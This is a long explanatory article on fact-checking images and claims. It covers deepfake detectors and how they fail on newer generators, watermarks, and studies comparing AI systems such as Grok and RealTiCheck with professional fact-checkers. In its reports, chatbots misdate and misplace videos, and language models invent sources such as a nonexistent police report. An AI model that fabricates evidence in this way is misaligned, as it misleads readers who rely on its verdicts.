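A checker usually starts by looking for the earliest copy. A reverse image search takes a picture, or a still from a video, and returns similar pictures from the web. If a copy is older than the event in the caption, the caption is false and the checker needs no forensic analysis. Finding no older copy proves much less, because one may exist that the search engine has not indexed. The checker must also open the older copy to confirm its date. When Full Fact asked ChatGPT about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, ChatGPT wrongly named an Israeli broadcaster, a date in October 2024 and a street in Tel Aviv.

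A checker can then establish the place by comparing shop signs, road markings and rooflines with maps and street-level photographs, and use shadows, weather or posters to narrow down the date. For the Glasgow video, the buildings around the station would be the obvious thing to compare.

The person who posted a picture may be able to supply the original file and other shots from the same occasion. The person shown in it may be able to say sooner whether it is real. In October 2025 a video appeared to show the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK, but he could say at once that he hadn't. Luck reports in *Democracy in the age of deepfakes* that someone had cloned his voice and put new words over the footage.

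An original file may also contain metadata, such as the camera model, the time and the editing software, but people can rewrite it. Uploading the file to social media or converting it to another format can also remove the metadata, according to Business Standard's *Google SynthID* (2025), so missing metadata is weak evidence of anything.

Programs can do parts of this procedure. Tonglet and colleagues' system, COVE, predicts an image's true context, then uses it to judge the caption. People could reuse the predicted context to check new captions for the same image. *MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) instead trained a model to recognise captions that misrepresent what a picture shows. The model reached an F1 of 0.968, but on validation data from the same constructed collection as its training examples. The caption "fire in Tel Aviv" doesn't contradict anything visible in a picture of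 a fire in Saudi Arabia, so such cases still require outside evidence.

### What a detector measures

A synthetic-media detector addresses only the first question. Its developers train it on files labeled "real" or "generated", typically with the same cross-entropy penalty as a wording-only classifier. Like that classifier, it does not look anything up. It learns traces that particular generators leave and scores each new file.

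Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, describe a detector called MAFDNet that uses several filters to bring out such traces. One of them subtracts from each pixel $x$ the average of the 3 × 3 block around it:

$$r = x - \text{Avg}_{3\times3}(x).$$

If a pixel has a brightness of 130 and its eight neighbours have 120, the average of all nine is 121.1 and the residual $r$, the pixel's difference from that average, is 8.9. In a smooth area the residual is close to zero, so the filter removes most of the scene and leaves fine texture. Other filters compare the colour channels or measure how much of the image's detail is in coarse patterns and how much is in fine ones. A neural network combines the results into a probability that the image is generated, and the detector labels it "generated" if the probability is above 0.5.

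These traces are easily lost. If resizing blurs the bright pixel from 130 to 122, its residual falls from 8.9 to 1.8, although a person would hardly notice the change. Compression also discards fine detail. Filming a screen or recording sound from a loudspeaker disturbs the traces further by adding those of the second device and its surroundings.

### Deepfakes from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Most of it came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, and includes both authentic files and deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered media).

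The table gives ROC-AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The first two columns are averages for three openly available detectors of each kind:

| Medium | Detectors' original tests | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best after fine-tuning | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues report average relative drops in detector scores of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The scores they list for the three video detectors imply a drop of about 41%. Both video figures understate the loss because guessing already scores 0.5. The open detectors lost roughly nine tenths or more of their advantage over guessing.

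Fine-tuning on 60% of the collection greatly improved audio and video detection, which suggests that outdated training data caused much of the failure. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy. The best image detector among them was right 99% of the time when it called an image fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The audio scores are probably too high, because the researchers labelled some of the hardest recordings as fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

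Background music, which people often add to fake recordings, lowered the fine-tuned audio detectors' accuracy by about 18%, mainly because they missed more fakes. Text on an image lowered accuracy by 9%. Detectors also did poorly on videos that mixed real and fake faces, since most are built on the assumption that a video is wholly real or wholly fake.

### Newer generators

Detectors can still score well on images from older generators. *GenShield* (2026) reports a mean accuracy of 94.9% on a benchmark of images from generators such as ProGAN and DALL-E 2, the newest of which date from 2022. Ding and colleagues tested 15 published detectors on 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, using 126,600 generated images and as many real ones on similar subjects. Most of the detectors were right about half the time, because they called nearly everything real. Three missed at least 99.8% of the generated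 images.

The researchers then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection and tested them on the rest, and on two other recent collections. These are the accuracies for some of them:

| Detector | As published | Retrained | Retrained, on DailyBench | Retrained, on Treasure-37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 52.9% | 78.5% | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| CNND | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| AIDE | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
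| LTD | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| MAFDNet | – | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

The second column covers the same 26 generators that supplied the training images, so the last two columns better indicate performance on unfamiliar material. Many of the errors in those two columns were false alarms. The retrained LTD mislabelled 90% of DailyBench's real images as generated, and AIDE mislabelled 79%. MAFDNet did better, but it still flagged 26% of the real images and detected only 65% of the generated ones. At those rates, if one picture in ten were generated, only about 22% of the images MAFDNet flagged would actually be generated.

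Other results on new generators are more encouraging. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents FOX, which had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.934 on 14 generators that all appeared after the release of the image collection its developers used to choose the final version. A newsroom would still have to choose a threshold that works on its own material.

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 commercial services, general language models and open detectors on 100 deliberately hard images. The commercial services typically did best, but some systems of all three kinds ranked the images well and still gave poor verdicts at their default threshold. Only 21 of the images were real, so a single false alarm changes a system's false-alarm rate by nearly five percentage points.

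Video detectors can also fail on fakes from newer generators. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking and 2,420 imitations from seven recent generators. They used these clips to test nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detector that scored best on a more recent collection of face fakes had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 there but 0.50, no better than chance, on the *DF26* clips. Another scored 0.93 on one version of the Wan 2.2 generator but 0.27 on Google's Veo 3.1, so it usually rated real clips as more likely to be fake than generated ones.

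The test applies detectors of altered faces to wholly generated scenes, so a drop was likely. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its score on Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, but its score on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 0.70. When they retrained it on LTX 2.3 clips instead, its average score fell. Newer training data can help a great deal, but it is hard to predict which generators it will help with.

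### Compression and sharing

A file shared online has usually been compressed and resized several times by the time a fact-checker sees it. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulated this for generated videos of crises. Multimodal language models fine-tuned to detect such videos caught 46.0% of them before the simulated sharing and 1.4% afterwards, because they called almost everything real. The same models did worse when the generator had real images to start from. They caught 70.5% of videos made from text alone, 42.7% of those that began with a real frame, and 28.3% of those with a real first and last frame.

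Compression can also make a detector look better than it is. If the real images in a collection are compressed files and the generated ones are not, a detector can learn to recognise the compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a later analysis of GenImage, a widely used benchmark, which found that detectors could exploit such differences in compression and resolution. Ding and colleagues saved all their images in the same compressed format to reduce the problem.

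### Provenance marks

Companies can also mark a file when they create it. C2PA, a technical standard behind the label "Content Credentials", attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The signature lets software detect later changes to the record. It doesn't show that a caption is true, so a genuine photograph with valid credentials can still have a false caption. Content Credentials are metadata, so they can be lost when someone uploads or converts a file.

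Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the image, video or sound itself. Google says the pattern survives cropping, filters and compression, according to UNIAN's *Google випустила новий інструмент для виявлення ШІ-контенту*. In October 2026 the company opened its SynthID Detector to the public. The detector can recognise marked files from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, but not from Meta, which has its own watermark, as Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* explains.

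If the detector finds no watermark, the file may be authentic, may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or may have lost its watermark. Suppose 50 of 100 suspicious images are generated and 30 of those have a readable watermark. Of the 70 images without one, 20 are generated, so finding no watermark lowers the probability that an image is generated only from 50% to 29%.

A watermark is stronger evidence, though it may come from a small edit to a real photograph. Full Fact found five apparently authentic photographs by or about British politicians that Google's tool classified as "made or edited with Google AI", although Engadget had expected a detector that only looks for a watermark to eliminate false positives. All five people who posted the photographs, or their staff, denied using AI. For one picture, the version of the tool for journalists reported "high confidence" and highlighted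 some trees in the background. Full Fact couldn't rule out an accidental edit, such as automatic brightening, and didn't try to measure how often such errors occur.

Google replied that checking pictures without prior suspicion makes an occasional false positive more likely. As with rare false posts, flags are less reliable when few pictures are marked. Suppose the tool finds 90% of marks and wrongly flags one unmarked picture in 1,000. If 1% of the pictures were marked, about one flag in ten would be false. If half were marked, as might be the case among suspicious pictures, about one flag in 900 would be false.

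On 15 October Google changed the tool so that it returned "Unsure" for the five pictures. Full Fact then found another flagged photograph, whose owner also denied using AI. Google has to balance two errors, because a lower threshold catches more marks that editing has weakened but also flags more unmarked files. Full Fact still uses the tool almost daily, but never as the only evidence.

### What people can see

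Shykula and colleagues also tested student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, on the clips without sound. The students recognised 52.6% of the generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones, an average of 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better than the paper suggests when it describes the 52.6% as barely above chance, because they called only 24% of the real clips fake. If they had seen no difference, they would have called about 24% of the generated clips fake too.

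The results varied widely between generators. The students recognised only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame, about as many as they would have by guessing at their usual rate, yet three detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on those clips. The students recognised 76.5% of Grok Imagine's clips, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 0.5 on them. People and detectors evidently use different traces, so combining them might catch more fakes, although the researchers didn't test this.

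Evidence about trained examiners is more limited. Chandra and colleagues estimate that forensic analysts would be at least 90% accurate on Deepfake-Eval-2024, but they inferred this from how often their own labellers agreed. In a second review of a sample, reviewers disagreed with the first label for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio files and 9% of images. The estimate also leaves out files the team couldn't label conclusively.

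The labellers, three experienced analysts and four research interns, also had much more information than a detector or a student with a silent clip. They could run reverse image searches, read published fact-checks and compare a clip with the full-length original. The 90% estimate therefore mainly reflects how well they could trace a file to its source, and doesn't show how well an expert can judge one by eye.

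### How much of a fact-checker's work this is

AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to the charity's *What's the harm?* (2026). Fact-checkers choose suspicious and prominent claims, so this figure doesn't measure how much of what people see online is faked with AI. Most of the charity's work is on other kinds of falsehood, and its biggest investigation of the May 2026 elections was about misleading bar charts in campaign leaflets.

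Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a report with the University of Westminster, assesses 112 examples from January 2025 to March 2026. They include false statements by chatbots as well as images, video and audio. According to the report, 94 left people with a substantively false or misleading understanding, and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

Full Fact judged that 46 of the 112 examples of AI fakery, or 41%, had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harm, such as violence, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had little or no such potential. The examples are not an exhaustive sample, so the 41% may not hold for AI fakery in general. Full Fact also assessed what the content could do and did not count how many people were harmed.

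## Professionals and machines on the same claims

Most tests of automated fact-checking compare a machine's verdicts with ones that professionals published months or years earlier. A fairer test gives both the same new claims before anyone has published a check. Arya and colleagues ran such a test for RealTiCheck, a system they presented in November 2026. Over six days, seven hired professionals checked 174 claims less than 24 hours old, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the system's.

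### RealTiCheck and its evidence threshold

RealTiCheck combines a language model with web search, according to *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers*, a Homeland Security Newswire article that first appeared on the researchers' university website. The model writes five questions that challenge the claim, an approach the researchers found more effective. For each question, the program takes the top ten results from news sources chosen by the user, splits them into passages and searches each passage for evidence about the claim. It then combines the results and labels the claim as supported or not supported.

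The system reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing test collections. Searching only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, keeping only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. At least on those collections, irrelevant pages seem to have lowered macro-F1 more than pages from lesser-known outlets did.

Arya and colleagues also compared ways of combining the evidence. A majority vote often did worse than a threshold, which is the minimum share of the evidence that must support a claim for the system to label it supported. If 5 of 12 passages (42%) support a claim and the other 7 only mention its subject, the claim would fail a majority vote or a 75% threshold but pass a 25% threshold. A low threshold makes sense for a claim that is a few hours old, since few outlets may have reported the detail in question.

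On the 174 new claims, a threshold of 75% gave a precision of 0.88 for the "supported" label, and a threshold of 25% gave an F1 of 0.83. Arya and colleagues suggest that an organisation could use a strict setting in routine work to keep false positives low, and a looser one during high-stakes events to raise recall. Even with the strict setting, about 12 of every 100 claims the system labelled "supported" would be ones that the professionals had not found supported, and an editor who never checked claims with that label would miss them.

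The F1 of 0.83 is harder to interpret because it depends on how many of the claims were supported. The claims came from mainstream news sites, so most were probably accurate. If the professionals had found 70% of them supported, a program that labeled every claim "supported" would have an F1 of 0.82. Precision and recall for the "not supported" label would show more directly whether the system can find the claims that fact-checkers most want to see.

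F1 rose to 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous. The university's article reported this as the tool agreeing with fact-checkers 87% of the time, which is a different measure and omits the restriction to unanimous claims. The article also describes the professionals as reviewing the tool's verdicts, but in the paper they check the claims themselves. If they had seen the tool's verdicts first, their own could have been influenced, and the agreement would mean less.

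A "supported" label also doesn't mean that a claim is true. "We are not saying that the claims are true or false," Deepak Kumar, the senior researcher, told the university. If several outlets repeat a minister's wrong figure without comment, the system may find ample support for it. A claim can get the label "not supported" because the news contradicts it or because no chosen outlet has covered it yet, and a professional would normally treat those two cases very differently.

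### Grok and hired professionals

Users of X can tag its chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search assistant, between February and September 2025. In the February 2026 version of the paper, professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 100 of these posts. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time, Perplexity's matched them 57.7% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

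A different version, reported in Wack and Warren (2026), *Fact-check?*, uses 188 posts and three professionals. Agreement with Grok is 57.9%, and agreement among the professionals is 59.3%. The gap is 1.4 points instead of 9.5, mainly because the professionals agree less with each other, though agreement with Grok is also higher. Results from samples this small can easily shift by several points, so neither gap is strong evidence on its own.

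*Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot, rightly describes Grok's agreement with professionals as only moderate, but the professionals' agreement with one another was moderate too. The two levels were nearly the same, but this doesn't show that Grok is as good as a professional, because minor and serious differences each count as one disagreement. Two professionals may differ because one calls a post misleading and the other calls it false, while Grok may differ from both by accepting an invented event.

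A better comparison would separate small differences from complete contradictions, as Renault and colleagues did for the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. The two gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both judged. One rated the post true and the other rated it false in 13.6% of cases, and they disagreed more mildly on the remaining third.

Versions of Grok accessed through the developer interface agreed with the professionals more often than the bot on X did. The rate at which these versions agreed with the professionals did not differ significantly from the rate at which the professionals agreed with one another. Testing a developer version can therefore make the public product look better than it is. OpenAI complained of the opposite problem in Full Fact's trial. Testers can avoid both problems by testing the product people use.

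Wack and Warren studied what sort of posts people doubt. They collected 47,899 requests made to Grok in January and February 2026. After excluding deleted posts and replies, they found 19,042 posts that Grok had rated either true or false. It rated 51.4% of them true. No professional checked these posts, so the figure doesn't measure Grok's accuracy.

As a partial check, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge a sample. Its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates are much higher than the 52.6% in the earlier study, but they exclude posts that received a mixed verdict from Grok or that Perplexity could not resolve. The two programs also search the same web, so they can repeat the same mistake.

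Professional verdicts include few true claims, so test collections built from them are a poor guide to checking the posts people ask about if even roughly half of those posts are accurate. Few services other than Grok confirm that a doubted post is accurate. X's Community Notes displays only notes that call a post misleading, although volunteers had written 2,981 notes that verified posts in Wack and Warren's collection. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts in their final sample carried a visible note of any kind. Grok fills part of this gap, but its answers are hard to check. About 30% named a source or gave a link, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% gave no evidence.

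### When the answer key is wrong

Because professionals often disagree, a machine marked wrong may have been right. *NewsBench* offers some evidence. Forum AI, the start-up that surveyed chatbots' answers about elections, built it to grade news answers automatically. A program splits each answer into single claims. Experts then look for outside evidence and mark a claim false only if good evidence clearly contradicts it. They count all other claims as true, including ambiguous ones.

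The experts still reached an alpha of only 0.39 on about 300 test claims. Many of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply the rule. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit, and two experts who knew the same facts could differ on whether enough countries have said so. A more senior expert settled such cases, and the company scored its AI judge against the result.

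The judge, which uses GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and can search the web, had a macro-F1 of 0.69 and an accuracy of 74%. Calling every claim true would have given a higher accuracy, 80%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.44. The published averages imply that the judge wrongly rejected about 27% of the claims that the experts accepted.

The test claims must have been unusually hard. When Forum AI used NewsBench to grade four chatbots, it rated between 0.85% and 4.3% of the claims in their answers as false. A judge that rejected 27% of ordinary accurate claims could not have produced such low figures.

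Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 cases in which the judge had marked a claim false and the experts had marked it true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim had a real ambiguity or technical fault. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Forum AI considers about 85% of all the judge's "false" verdicts correct or defensible, including those the experts had already agreed with.

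The 60% combines mistakes by the experts with ambiguous claims. If some restrictions remained, the claim about Iran was wrong, and so was its label in the answer key. But the experts' rule was to mark ambiguous claims true, so a judge that rejected one was wrong under that rule, even if its reasoning was sensible. A separate count of the experts' clear mistakes would be more useful. Neither expert mistakes nor ambiguity explains the judge's errors in the other 40% of cases, which covers more than 80 claims.

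The review also looked for errors in the answer key only where correcting them would raise the judge's score. Suppose a judge agrees with the experts on 80 of 100 claims, and a review of the other 20 finds that the judge was right about 5. Its accuracy seems to rise from 80% to 85%. But if the judge and the experts were both wrong on 5 of the 80 claims they agreed on, its true accuracy is still 80%. Forum AI also has an interest in the result, because it publishes chatbot ratings made with this judge.

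Even so, the review is good evidence against treating every expert label as fact. Usmanova and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AVeriTeC and the other collections they tested, though their reviewers were language models. A sound review would include a random sample of agreements as well as disagreements, and would not tell reviewers which verdict came from the machine. Until someone does that, a few points of disagreement between a machine and the experts could be due to the machine's errors, the experts' errors, or both.

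### Is manual fact-checking over?

In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) argues that machines should now do nearly all the initial work of checking a claim. He has built automated fact-checkers for eight years and recently wrote an agent for checking photographs. In November 2026 he gave it 82 photographs from X and let it run overnight. It was finishing the last of them by morning. After reading the results, he judged that hardly anyone could have done as well.

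One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies on the shelves, although the publisher had announced that edition for June 2005. Caulfield says the picture carries a SynthID watermark, which his software can't read, so the agent had to find other evidence.

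Another picture showed the wrestler John Cena in a red dress. The agent traced it to a 2023 photograph from a Melbourne film set by matching his pose, a car and the pattern on a wall. Someone had replaced his checked miniskirt with the dress. Professionals do this kind of tracing with a reverse image search, and a reader can confirm the result by comparing the two pictures.

Caulfield writes that the agent's output "requires human validation", and he expects fact-checking to thrive as a profession. He predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a mostly automated process that handles claims in batches.

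The 82 checks show what a good agent can do, but they don't establish its error rate. Caulfield built the system and judged its work himself, and he doesn't report comparing each verdict with one reached independently by another checker. Even if an outsider had found all 82 correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, and it could be higher on other material. In many of the checks, the system also found that fact-checkers had already dealt with the picture or a similar one. This will keep working only if those professionals keep publishing, and the number of active fact-checking projects is falling.

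Working fact-checkers have mostly described a different experience, such as the 39 major errors in Full Fact's trial. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, asked Grok whether it was dependable, and Grok replied that it was not fully dependable on its own. That reply is weak evidence, since a model's description of itself doesn't measure its accuracy.

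Grok also wrongly dated a video of an October 2025 protest against Donald Trump to 2017. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a proposed Community Note contained a wrong claim about the same footage, and a screenshot of the note spread before volunteers had finished rating it. People then accused the broadcaster MSNBC of manipulation. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* suggests that Grok may rely too much on such notes. A reverse image search found no copy of the video from before October 2025, and two days later Grok gave the right year.

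Fact-checkers' own reports on Grok include some positive findings. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews a year of Grok's replies that mentioned the Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh. Grok sometimes missed manipulated wartime images, but sometimes answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. Indicator, which runs a public tracker of requests to Grok, advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story or war image, though it accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts.

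Examples can't settle the question between Caulfield and his opponents. Fact-checkers work on hard claims and have more reason to write about a chatbot's mistakes than its successes, while an inventor is more likely to show his system's best work. The two sides are also describing different products, since Grok usually answers within seconds and Caulfield's agent could run all night. If the agent took eight hours and handled the photographs one at a time, it spent about six minutes on each. That is enough time to open an interview or compare two photographs, but far less than the several hours a journalist can spend on a single check.

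A decisive test would give Caulfield's agent and several professionals the same new claims, without showing either the other's answers. RealTiCheck's experiment had roughly this design, but it covered only text claims and a system with a fixed series of steps. A second group of professionals would correct the agent's drafts, because Caulfield proposes using the agent under supervision.

### People and models together

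A third view is that people and models should share the work, because each catches some of the other's mistakes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CANDY*, tested this in China with 48 volunteers, 12 at each of four levels of education from elementary school to a master's degree. None were described as professional fact-checkers. They judged 140 claims, and each person worked unaided, with a search engine, with GPT-4o, or with a version of GPT-4o that could retrieve web pages. Half of the claims were from after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff.

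These are the shares of correct verdicts on the newer claims:

| Help available | Elementary | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 66.3% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| Search engine | 72.3% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o with web pages | 76.7% | 79.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |

GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time. People with a master's education were right 72.7% of the time without help and 82.7% with the model, about ten points better than either alone. If the person's errors and the model's were independent, the two would disagree on about 40% of the claims, and the person would have to be right in about three-quarters of those cases to reach 82.7%. Volunteers with only elementary schooling did barely better with GPT-4o than the model did alone, which suggests many of them mostly adopted its answers.

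For a newsroom, the fair comparison is with people who already use a search engine. Compared with a search engine, GPT-4o with web pages added 3 to 5 points on the newer claims. On the older claims, it added 12 points for the least educated group but only 2 for the most educated. Guo, Yang and colleagues write that GPT-4o consistently helped more than the search engine, but in their own figures undergraduates did slightly better with the search engine on newer claims, as did the master's group on older ones.

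Each figure in the table averages only three people, so differences of a point or two mean little. The labels came from Chinese rumour-refuting sites, which may follow the official account of an event. Still, the gain over unaided judgement appears at every level of education and is the most direct evidence here for sharing the work between people and machines. It is unclear how much of that gain would hold for professionals, who search better than most people and also telephone sources.

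Professional newsrooms have tried using AI more narrowly, to find claims worth checking while people decide the verdict. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes one such tool, which searches material such as long videos. The charity says more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use its tools every day. In one case, the software found the part of a two-hour podcast that contained serious misinformation about vaccines. In another, it found several MPs repeating the same misleading claim about migrant numbers, so staff could ask each of them for a correction.

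Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports on a pilot of the tools in Arabic. More than 25 organisations took part, and 15 answered surveys before and after using them. Thirteen said the tools made their work significantly faster, and 13 said they could monitor more outlets. Twelve could now check speeches live, including seven that could not before. Google then cut its funding, and the Arab newsrooms lost access in 2025.

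These are good results for speed, but they rely on newsrooms' own reports to the tools' maker, and newsrooms that found the software useful may have been more likely to answer. The survey results don't show whether the published verdicts became more accurate. That matters less for software that only finds claims, because a person still checks them.

Writing the fact-checking article is harder to automate. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2026), Sahnan, Corney and colleagues interviewed experts at fact-checking organisations about what such an article needs, then built QRAFT, a system of language-model agents that drafts one. Professional fact-checkers who evaluated the drafts preferred them to drafts from earlier systems, but judged them much worse than articles written by experts.

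### What machine verdicts do to readers

Millions of people now see automated verdicts that no professional has reviewed, and errors in those verdicts matter more the more readers believe them. In an early experiment, DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). The model correctly labelled most of the false headlines, yet on average readers became no better at telling true from false. They believed true headlines less when the model had wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

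The second effect is harder for designers to handle, because a system that reports uncertainty is usually working properly, but some readers evidently took "unsure" as a sign that the headline might be true. A newsroom that publishes a verdict of "not enough evidence" needs to explain what evidence is missing.

Renault and colleagues got better results with later chatbots. In their experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity, so being transparent about the model can apparently make a fact-check less persuasive to some of the people who most need it.

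The two experiments are compatible, because an average gain can include harm from individual errors. If every verdict moved a reader's belief by the same amount, toward the truth when correct and away from it when wrong, the errors of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time would cancel a quarter of the gain from its correct verdicts. The harm would fall mainly on readers who ask about breaking news and other subjects the chatbot often gets wrong.

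### Which tasks to hand over

Monitoring is the safest task to delegate to software, because a person sees each claim it finds before publication and a bad suggestion wastes only a little time. People still need to set the criteria for choosing among those claims. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) describes a study in which 16 professional fact-checkers considered several factors, in a rough order of priority, when they chose claims. A tool that gives each claim a single score hides those factors, so an editor can't tell whether a claim ranks high because it is harmful or because it is popular.

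Machines can also search for earlier fact-checks and original photographs, since a person can open the results and check them. Sorting claims by how well the news supports them is riskier, because people may not recheck the claims the system clears. At RealTiCheck's strict setting, a random sample of 20 from every 100 cleared claims would contain two or three that the professionals had not found to be supported. Checking the sample would reveal the problem, but the other nine or ten such claims would still get through.

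People should keep the final verdict on new or disputed claims, the interviews and the request for a correction. They also have to review what the machine drafts, and checking the verdict alone isn't enough. Guo, Yang and colleagues found 4,891 flawed explanations among 22,000 that language models had written, and 428 of the flawed ones accompanied a correct verdict. These are some of the errors that a reviewer must be able to catch:

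| Error | Example | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| An invented source | A model cited a police report to confirm 12 killings in Jilin that never happened | Open every source, and reject references to unnamed reports |
| The wrong date or place | Grok placed a 2025 protest video in 2017 | Find the earliest copy and compare the scenes |
| A lost qualifier | Models read "no conclusive evidence" that phones cause brain cancer as saying that they do | Compare the verdict with the exact words of the claim |
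| Outdated facts | Models gave a former officeholder as the current one | Check the date of the source for anything that can change |
| Repetition mistaken for support | Several outlets carry one minister's figure | Trace the figure to its origin |

The first of these was the most common fault in the Chinese study, with 1,703 of the 4,891 cases. When the researchers reworded claims that had caused errors as questions, the share of GPT-4o's explanations with invented facts fell to 14%. A newsroom can make that change to its prompts for free, though someone still has to open the links.

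Missing evidence is the hardest error to catch because nothing in the draft points to it. Even if every link in a draft about Morgan Griffith's emissions claim were sound, a reviewer would still need a separate search to find the later rise.
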